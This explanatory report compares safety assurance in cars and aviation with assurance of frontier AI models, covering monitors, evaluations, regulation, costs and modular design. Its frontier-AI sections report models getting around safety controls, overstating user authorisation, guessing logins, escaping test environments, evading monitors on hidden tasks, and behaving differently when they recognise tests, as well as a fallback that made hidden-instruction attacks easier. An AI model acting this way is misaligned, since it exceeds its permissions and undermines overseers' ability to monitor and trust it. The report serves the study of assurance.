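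The split into D and QM could let a neural network plan a car's route under ordinary quality management, while a level D monitor blocks any plan that would cause a collision. The monitor would have to detect the collision without relying on the network. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a network that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working as its developers built it. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortfalls in performance. A correct split therefore does not show that the monitor will detect what the network missed.

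Aviation's rules are stricter. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that if the monitor and backup are at level A, the complex function may drop to level C but no further. Designers can take this reduction only once, so they can't claim it for the whole system and then again for a part of it. They must also show that the monitor correctly detects every failure of the complex function in all operating conditions, and that no such failure can disable the monitor.

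Fenn and colleagues think engineers could isolate the monitor well enough, but doubt that engineers can meet the other two conditions for a learned component. DO-178C also becomes hard for a neural network to meet at level C. So even if a monitor removes the need for level A evidence about the network, the designer may still lack acceptable evidence for level C. ASTM's approach avoids this problem by not requiring the usual evidence for the monitored function, but it was designed mainly for drones, which carry no passengers.

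### How much does a monitor help?

Suppose a component fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the two fail independently and the fallback always works, the accident rate is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

or one accident in 10 million hours. Two fairly ordinary parts have together achieved a rate that neither could approach alone.

Now suppose that 1% of the component's failures also defeat the monitor, perhaps because low sun blinds both of their cameras. The monitor still misses one in 1,000 of the rest. If f is the component's failure rate, c the share of failures that defeat both parts and m the share of the remaining failures that the monitor misses, then

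accident rate = f × [c + (1 − c) × m]

With f = 1/10,000, c = 0.01 and m = 0.001, the accident rate is about 1.1 per million hours, 11 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

| Failures that defeat both parts | Other failures the monitor misses | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million hours |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 million hours |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 910,000 hours |
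| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 million hours |

In the last row, the monitor is a thousand times better at catching ordinary failures, but accidents are only about 9% rarer. An engineer in this position should spend money on making the two parts fail for different reasons, for example by giving them different sensors.

It is rarely safe to assume that components fail independently. Even separately written programs tend to fail together, as 27 student versions of one program did in a 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson, who designed the experiment, later answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend safety monitors for driverless cars, but tell developers not to assume independence and to estimate shared failures from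 experimental data where possible.

Collecting that data takes a lot of testing. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that the component fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing. That is a thousandth of the 30 million hours needed to show that the whole system has less than one accident in 10 million hours. But to show that the monitor misses fewer than one failure in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 dangerous failures, all of them caught. If they wait for failures to occur naturally, at one per 10,000 hours, this takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system.

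Testers can cause failures deliberately or simulate them, which is much faster than waiting for them to happen. But they can only test failures that they have thought of or that a simulator can produce, and the failures that the monitor misses may be ones nobody expected. The saving is more convincing if engineers can prove that the monitor works for every possible command, as they can for the sorting program or, given accurate measurements, the braking rule. They then need much less evidence about how the complex component fails.

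### When the monitor has to be learned too

The braking rule requires the monitor to have the wall's position. On a real road, a car gets this information from its perception system, which usually uses neural networks to turn camera, radar and laser measurements into a list of objects. A monitor that uses the same list can catch a plan that is dangerous given the listed objects, but it can't detect that a pedestrian is missing from the list.

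A monitor with its own perception system could find the pedestrian, but it would probably need a neural network as well. Fenn and colleagues point out that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. Those monitors then need the same kind of evidence as the component they were meant to make cheaper to assure. Designers must also decide which system to believe when the two disagree. Critics of independent monitors argue that the main perception system will have had more resources and will usually be better.

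A simpler monitor can check the conditions instead of the objects. If developers trained a network only in good visibility, a separate sensor could detect fog or darkness and trigger the fallback. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include an environmental guard of this kind in their templates for safety arguments, alongside guards for the system's health and its behaviour. An environmental guard works only if engineers know which conditions cause the network to fail, and it does not catch the network's mistakes in ordinary-looking scenes.

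Engineers can also correct a network's output without replacing the network. Fenn and colleagues describe a method that enlarges the boxes a network draws around objects. If a box overlaps the real object by at least a known amount, engineers can calculate how much to enlarge it so that it contains the whole object. The method can compensate for a badly placed box, but not for an object the network misses, because there is then no box to enlarge. In another method, the system replaces a network's estimate of road grip with a worst-case value whenever the network reports high uncertainty. This fails when the estimate is wrong but the reported uncertainty is low.

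Even a perfect monitor helps only if the system has something safe to switch to. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. A safe fallback is hardest to find when designers chose a learned component because conventional software could not do the job. A conventional backup can then do only something simpler, such as pulling over, and even that may require good perception.

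False alarms can make the fallback itself dangerous. Suppose the monitor wrongly takes over once every 100 hours, and each takeover has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident. False alarms then cause one accident per million hours, ten times as many as the original system with independent failures. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces these accidents but misses more real failures. Frequent takeovers also reduce performance, because the simple controller is slower or more cautious than the one it replaces. Repeated switching between the two controllers can also become unsafe.

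### Five designs for automated driving

Developers of driverless cars differ in how much they check and what they check it with. In an "end-to-end" design, a neural network takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs steering and braking commands or a path to follow. Such a network could in principle learn from experience without engineers deciding which details of a scene matter. But a monitor has little information about how the network reached a decision.

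NVIDIA's design is the closest of the five to Simplex. The company describes two complete driving systems, one "safety-certified" and the other end-to-end, with its Alpamayo model running on the second. TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that an evaluator returns control to a "simpler, safer guardrail system" when the car is not very confident. Sha's switching rule instead depends on whether the car could still recover. If the confidence estimate comes from the learned model, the evaluator may leave the model in control when the model is wrong but its confidence is high. Using two systems also means paying to develop both and fitting the car with enough computing power to run both.

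Waymo's design has one main learned system and a separate check on its plans. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of the model exchange long lists of numbers that people cannot easily read, and the whole model can be trained together. The model also outputs a structured description of objects, their attributes and a map of the road, which a validation layer in the car can use to check a proposed path. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar structured descriptions because safety requirements concern objects and distances, not pixels.

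Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the validation layer "AI-based", so it is not a simple verified controller in Sha's sense, although it checks paths against fixed physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes the layer as independent, but its 2025 post says the main model generates both the car's path and signals for validating that path. If the model has missed a pedestrian, those signals may be wrong too, unless the layer has other information. Neither post gives the share of failures that affect both parts. Waymo's safety record shows how well the combination performs, but not how much of that is due to the validation layer.

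Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, calls its approach "Verifiable AI". Learned models propose and rank manoeuvres, while fixed rules that Aurora calls invariants exclude some of them. One such rule is to stop at a red light. An assessor can read the rule and test whether the software applies it, which is much easier than finding the same rule in a network's weights. The lorry still has to recognise the red light, so the assessor also needs evidence about its perception.

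Tesla and the British company Wayve rely more heavily on end-to-end networks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older code for such a network after finding human values hard to write as rules. The article also argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo, whose researchers have built EMMA, a model that maps camera data directly to a planned path. EMMA also outputs objects and parts of the road map, so an end-to-end model can still produce information that a monitor could check.

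Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end designs and rejected them. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such designs could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, which gives this judgement some weight. But as Axios points out, the standards Waymo wants would also favour Waymo, which has spent more than 15 years building and testing its system. Waymo has not published a comparison that would let outsiders check the claim.

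Waymo once used separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, but found this impossible to maintain at scale. It now uses fewer, larger models and keeps the structured outputs and the validation layer for checking. This suggests that developers can reduce assurance costs without dividing all the software into small parts, as long as a monitor can examine the information it needs.

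### What regulators have accepted

American regulators have mostly permitted vehicles to operate without approving particular architectures. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves driving software before sale. States set rules for driverless operation. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day. Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, when Texas did not yet require a permit for the driving system. Neither case shows that a regulator preferred a validation layer or a set of invariants to an end-to-end network.

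The more end-to-end designs first reached public roads with people supervising them. Tesla sells its system to the public as driver assistance, and when it began robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in each car. At the end of 2025, its California permit still allowed testing only with a driver. Wayve has tested in London with safety drivers, and British rules allow such testing without prior approval of the software.

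NVIDIA's software is also entering the market in cars that a driver supervises, starting with the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes a later model designed to support robotaxis, with both driving systems running in parallel. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* cites development processes certified by TÜV SÜD, a private German testing company. That certificate covers how NVIDIA develops its products and does not permit a car to drive itself.

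Driver supervision makes it cheaper to bring a system to market because the driver serves as both monitor and fallback, so the developer does not have to assure an automatic substitute. ASTM's standard likewise allows a person to act as the recovery function. But people can be slow to notice a problem and take over. A Boeing test pilot needed ten seconds to respond to MCAS in the simulator, and in that time a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres. A developer who wants to remove the driver has to build a fallback that works by itself and produce the evidence that supervision had made unnecessary.

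## What does assuring a frontier AI model involve, and what does it cost?

Companies that build frontier models do most of the assurance work themselves. They choose the tests, judge whether the results are good enough, and publish much of the evidence with the model. European and Californian laws require them to disclose parts of this work, but they do not have to wait for either government to accept the evidence before release.

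Anthropic publishes long accounts of its testing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

### What a developer does before release

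Some tests measure what a malicious user could do with the model. Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few specialists able to develop a new weapon.

Many of these tests use a version of the model without its usual safety training, because refusals would hide what it can do. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided in advance that a score above 0.80 would be notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Experts also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third expert rated it 0. Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the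 lower threshold but not the higher one, partly because it made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

A third threshold concerns AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic used to run automated tests for this, but recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them, so it relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had a similar problem. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's estimate that an earlier Claude model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval was 8.5 to 55 hours.

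When tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, more depends on judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next version's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the threshold decisions "a function of vibes", although he thinks most are good. He disputes the decision on automated research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly three times. In September, Anthropic said that its model had not crossed the threshold, partly on the grounds that the company saw no sustained doubling.

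An alignment assessment looks for harmful things a model might do when no user is malicious. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, reviewed hundreds by hand, and measured activity inside the network. It also monitored its staff's use of the model and found that in fewer than 0.01% of responses, the model got around a safety control or did something similar, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic also discovered that some training exercises had rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that this habit had spread to other exercises. It removed the faulty exercises from the training of later models.

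Outside evaluators check part of this work. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and was given Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR was not paid for the evaluation, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For the November version, METR (2026) tested an early snapshot and recorded its observations almost seven weeks before release.

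This is much weaker than certification, because METR depended heavily on information from Anthropic, did not set out to verify that the company had complied with its own policy, and could not stop the release. But outside evaluators do find things that developers miss. Anthropic acknowledges that they caught several recent incidents that its internal evaluations did not. One partner saw Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment, and then found that the previous version had used the same exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

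### How the argument differs from an aircraft's

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains something close to a safety case. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, some with supporting claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and the seventh is that Anthropic has considered the right threats. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three weeks later, it revised only the claims that the new model affected.

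The first claim needed the most attention. In one test, a model tries to complete a hidden task on a computer system without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time in one setting and 14% in another, compared with 15% for the earlier Mythos Preview, against the weaker monitor in use when that model came out. Anthropic decided the claim still held, partly because it had since upgraded the monitor. It also acknowledged that the alignment evidence was somewhat weaker than for the previous model, because staff had used the new one for less time.

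An aircraft's safety case starts from requirements, and engineers write tests to match them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the model should behave, but no document could specify the right response to every request. For example, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to state something false when the harm seemed low. A tester must make a value judgement to decide which of those responses are failures.

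An aircraft maker also knows the altitudes and speeds at which its product will fly, but users keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. Anthropic reports that its automated audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Showing that test responses resemble those the model will give in use is much harder than collecting enough of them. By the 3/p rule, a developer needs 3 million responses with no instance of a behavior to show with 95% confidence that the model shows it in fewer than one in a million responses, and can generate them in parallel.

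The resemblance is particularly doubtful if the model can recognise a test. In 43% of transcripts from the audit of Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found signs in the network's internal activity that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected one of its choices. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

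That missing information can determine whether testing reveals a danger at all. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised a random 43% of tests, the measured rate would be 0.57 per 1,000, which is too low but still a clear warning. If it recognised nearly every test for that particular danger, perhaps because such tests look staged, the measured rate would be close to zero, however many tests of the same kind were run.

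New versions also arrive much faster than in aviation. In 2026, Anthropic issued system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 September) and Opus 5.5 (22 September), and it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. These six releases were about a month apart on average.

Anthropic keeps up by reusing evidence from earlier models. For a model that does not advance the frontier, it may skip expensive studies such as trials that measure how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. The FAA allows similar shortcuts, but a series of modest changes can add up to a system that needs a new assessment, as with the 737 MAX. Mowshowitz doubts that comparing each Claude model with the last will reveal a major change in ability before it happens.

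### What the law requires

Frontier AI law mainly requires developers to report to the public or an authority what they have done. The EU has gone furthest towards requiring them to prove safety, which means meeting a standard, usually by persuading someone else before release that they have met it.

| Law | Takes effect | What the developer must report or publish | What it must do about the risk |
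|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Technical documents and serious incidents; under the code, a report justifying the release | Evaluate the model and reduce serious risks; under the code, release it only if the developer judges those risks acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents within 15 days | Follow its own framework |
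| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Follow its own framework |

All three laws reserve their main safety duties for developers or models above certain size thresholds.

The EU's code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The report that signatories send to the EU's AI Office must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. This is nearly a safety case, except that the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need the AI Office's approval. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must also make particular people responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and assuring risk, and give them enough staff, money and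 computing power.

The EU can act if it finds the evidence inadequate. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its capacity to check the answers is limited, since the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

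Reporting duties also do not guarantee that a regulator hears about problems early. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to 高's 2026 article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

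The AI Act comes closer to requiring certification for AI used for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system, although in many cases it can do the assessment itself. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

California requires developers to report how much they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using models internally, so the law covers some models that are never released to the public. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators and the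 governor later dropped that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his order does not repeal them. The federal government also has powers that were not designed for AI safety, such as export controls. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page in a software product's documentation, records that access to both models was suspended on 12 June 2026 after an export-control directive. Export controls limit who may receive a technology, so evidence that a model is safe may not be enough to satisfy them.

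### What the work costs

Cost figures exist for parts of this work, but they do not add up to a reliable total for assuring one frontier model. Automated tests can be cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton reported that more than 21,000 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Those benchmarks measured ordinary skills such as coding and did not need biologists or secure facilities.

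Investigating an incident can take far more computing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged.

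At list prices, that review might cost roughly $1.1 million if each transcript had 10,000 tokens, or $4 million if each had 50,000. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and the estimates assume that each review added 1,000 written tokens. Both transcript lengths are guesses, and Anthropic probably pays less than its list price to run its own models.

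Expert time is harder to price. Anthropic says the alignment assessment for Mythos 5.1 drew on "many person-days", which could mean 50 or 1,000. At an assumed $2,000 a day, 50 days would cost $100,000 and 1,000 would cost $2 million. METR charged no fee for its evaluation but used its own staff's time, so what the developer paid understates the cost of outside checking.

The best-known compliance estimates are for high-risk AI systems, which are a different kind of product from frontier models. A 2021 study for the European Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system for them at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A frontier developer's legal and reporting work could cost several times as much without becoming a large part of its budget.

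Training costs are also uncertain. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that the hardware and energy used to train GPT-4 cost about $40 million, and projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. If testing, expert time and compliance came to $10 million for one model, that would be a quarter of the GPT-4 figure but only 1% of a billion-dollar run. Frontier assurance looks inexpensive partly because nobody is attempting a full proof like the seL4 team's or trying to show a failure rate like those in aviation.

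Delay could easily cost more than the tests. If a new model would bring in an extra $50 million a week (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost $300 million. Developers therefore have a strong reason to prefer tests that finish quickly. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers spend too little on safety research because its costs come upfront and much of the benefit goes to others. For example, a developer that invents better tests pays for work that benefits every developer. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the argument does not depend on insurance.

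### When the evidence falls short

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cybersecurity abilities. On 1 September the company said that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold, but that it would still release the model broadly soon. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

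Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos follows the same approach. Fable works somewhat like a system with a run-time monitor. One program screens all its traffic for signs of cybersecurity work, and another decides whether to block what the first flags. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can then answer instead. Anthropic accepts that this blocks some harmless requests, so customers lose some performance.

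The fallback can also be the weak point, as it can in a car or aircraft. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against attackers who hide instructions in material that the model reads during coding work. The older fallback model answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attackers succeeded in about 10% of those, but in none of the 369 that Fable answered. The safeguard against cyber misuse had therefore made hidden-instruction attacks easier by passing requests to the older model. The test gave attackers 200 attempts at each scenario and let them practise on it beforehand, so success rates in normal use should be lower. An additional monitor cut the overall success rate from 9.3% to 2.1%.

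A developer can also keep a model for its own use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, so the lack of a release does not show that this model failed a safety test.

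Other internal models do seem to be causing that kind of concern. Mills (2026) reported in the November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and the article does not estimate how many employees agree with them, so it is stronger evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies than of how dangerous the models are.

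OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. It also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use keeps a model away from malicious customers, but the developer's own staff still give it access to code and computer systems. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of them than through customers' use.

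## Could assurance requirements favour AI systems built from separate modules?

A frontier model is usually a single large network, and an update can change how it behaves on any task, so its developer can't be sure how much of the earlier assurance evidence still applies. If a system is built from separate modules with defined interfaces, its developer could replace one module and keep most of the evidence about the others. Stricter assurance requirements could therefore give developers a reason to build modular AI systems, as long as the modules don't affect one another in ways that undermine that evidence.

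### The case for modules

A module with one job is easier to test than a general-purpose model. For example, engineers can test a module that reads dates from invoices on thousands of invoices whose dates they already know, and they will rarely disagree about what counts as an error.

Developers can also give a module narrower permissions. An assistant that can read a customer's email but not send any cannot email private messages to an attacker, even if a malicious message takes control of it. It could still give the customer a false summary, but the worst outcome is less serious. Aviation's assurance levels similarly require less evidence for components that can do less harm.

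The largest saving could come from re-assurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer updates a single model twelve times a year and each full reassessment costs $20 million, for a total of $240 million a year. If the developer could divide the system into ten equal modules and change only one per update, assessing the changed module would cost $2 million. If checking that it still works with the others cost another $1 million, the annual total would be 12 × $3 million, or $36 million.

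More generally, let C be the cost of a full assessment, k the number of equal modules, n the number that change in an update and I the cost of the interface checks. Then

cost per update = nC/k + I

The modular system is cheaper as long as I is less than C × (1 − n/k). In the example, the saving disappears if interface checks cost $18 million per update. If each update changed three modules instead of one, the annual cost would rise to $84 million, and the saving would disappear if interface checks cost $14 million per update.

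Interface checks may also grow faster than the number of modules. Ten modules form 45 pairs that might affect each other, while twenty form 190. If checking all the pairs costs $1 million for ten modules, the same price per pair gives these costs for an update that changes one module:

| Modules | Pairs | Changed module ($ million) | All pairs ($ million) | Total per update ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
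| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 45 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 190 | 1 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 780 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 17.8 |

At these prices, ten modules is about the best number, and forty save very little. Engineers can reduce the number of pairs by routing all communication between modules through one coordinator, but three or more modules can still interact in ways that no pair does.

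The modular system must also be nearly as good as the single model. In the example, the modular system saves $204 million a year. If the single model earned $5 billion a year and the modular version earned 5% less, the $250 million in lost revenue would exceed the saving.

### Drexler's services model

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could have very broad abilities without being a single agent. In his model, "Comprehensive AI Services", separate systems perform bounded tasks such as translating text or designing an aircraft. Some services coordinate others, criticise their proposals or test new products, and some develop new services when people need them.

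Drexler offered this both as a description of how AI was developing and as advice. Software engineers already divide large programs by function and hide the details of each part behind an interface, because the programs would otherwise be too hard to maintain. He expected AI developers to do the same for commercial reasons, and thought keeping to this pattern would improve safety without slowing progress. If he was right, assurance requirements would only reinforce a choice developers were already making.

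The prediction has been partly right. Drexler thought that distinct systems would, or readily could, provide services as different as translation and theorem proving, but one language model can now do both. The products built around these models are more modular, with search tools, filters and sometimes several agents. Drexler writes in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that systems with many components have become dominant. He proposes that competing models suggest plans, people choose a plan with AI advice, and specialised systems carry it out with limited authority and resources. People could then trust the system because of its structure, without any single component having to be reliable.

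This argument is weaker if one service needs broad abilities. A module that can plan a complicated project needs abilities that cover most of what the project involves, so an assessor may need to examine it almost as thoroughly as a single general model. If this planner accounts for $15 million of the $20 million assessment and changes in every update, re-assurance costs $192 million a year, even if nothing else changes and interface checks cost only $1 million per update. The saving is then 20% instead of 85%.

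### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "Guaranteed Safe AI", in which components outside the AI have to show that its actions are safe. Engineers write a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A "gatekeeper" allows an action only if a verifier proves that it meets the specification, or that its chance of causing harm is below a limit. The AI can remain opaque, as the complex controller can in the Simplex architecture, but the world model has to cover everything relevant that the action might affect.

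Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. It originally planned to fund a team to build specialised AI that would work with the verification tools, but cancelled the competition for that funding before choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

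In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, his successor, Ammann, describes a second change. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for training AI into the verification tools. It had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, but it now considers timely international agreement less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and other designs, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA gave up on building a specialised AI, but it still expects people to want general AI systems to produce separate products that can be checked.

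### Minimising trust in AI components

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call Guaranteed Safe AI speculative and start from established safety engineering. They advise designers to trust AI components as little as possible and to surround them with simpler parts that check or limit what the AI components do.

How far engineers can follow this advice depends on how much of the system is AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a range from cars that use AI for perception to products that are little more than a general language model with a prompt. If a system has a specific purpose, engineers can list the harms it could cause and work out how dependable each part must be. They have no such list for a general assistant, and its correct behaviour is hard to specify or check. A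 component that monitors the assistant will probably need AI too, and should then be demonstrably more reliable than the assistant.

Bloomfield and Rushby ask policymakers to "incentivize or require" external monitoring and partitioning, particularly in high-risk uses. The frontier AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not require developers to partition their systems. A developer might still do so to reduce compliance costs, but the saving is limited because these laws require little formal evidence.

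To define the interfaces that partitioning needs, Zheng and colleagues propose giving each learned component a contract that states the conditions it assumes and the properties its output should have. A pedestrian detector's contract might assume daylight and a clean lens, and state how far a reported position may be from the true one. When the assumptions fail, the detector should report that it cannot give a reliable answer. Engineers could then test a car's planning software against the contract instead of a particular detector. If a new detector met the old contract, they would not have to test the planner again, which could keep the cost of interface checks low. But someone would still have to show that the neural network meets its contract, and Zheng and colleagues list combining such evidence across a whole system as an unsolved research problem.

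### Filters and routers

A filter is a separate program that screens what goes into a language model or comes out of it. Developers can retrain it without changing the main model, and they can measure its error rates because its job is narrow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that Anthropic's filters reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7% and led the model to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. On a service with 100 million ordinary requests a day, that would be 380,000 extra refusals daily.

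Newer filters need much less computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which one filter screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second filter that uses more computing. The system needed a fortieth of the computing of a design that applied the second filter to every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) proposes that developers replace all-purpose models with specialists and a router that sends each request to whichever model seems best suited to it. "Judge" models would help with the choice by scoring each candidate on qualities such as accuracy. The paper argues that a specialist has a narrower range of inputs to test, and that people with the right expertise can assess it more easily. Developers could also correct one specialist without affecting the others, whereas correcting one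 skill of a general model often damages another.

These are plausible reasons to expect cheaper re-assurance, but Quirke and colleagues did not measure costs, and many of them work for Martian, which sells model routing. A specialist may also be a general model with extra training, and so keep many abilities its job does not need. A legal specialist that can still write malware needs the same cybersecurity tests as a general model. The router needs assurance too, because it determines which model's weaknesses a user is exposed to. Anthropic had this problem when Fable 5.1's safeguards passed requests to an older model that was easier to attack.

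### Removable knowledge

Developers may also be able to make part of a single network removable. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's weights, so that developers can easily remove it after training. One way is to reserve some weights and update only those when the training text concerns, say, dangerous virology. Setting the reserved weights to zero afterwards should remove what the model learned from that text and leave most of its other abilities intact.

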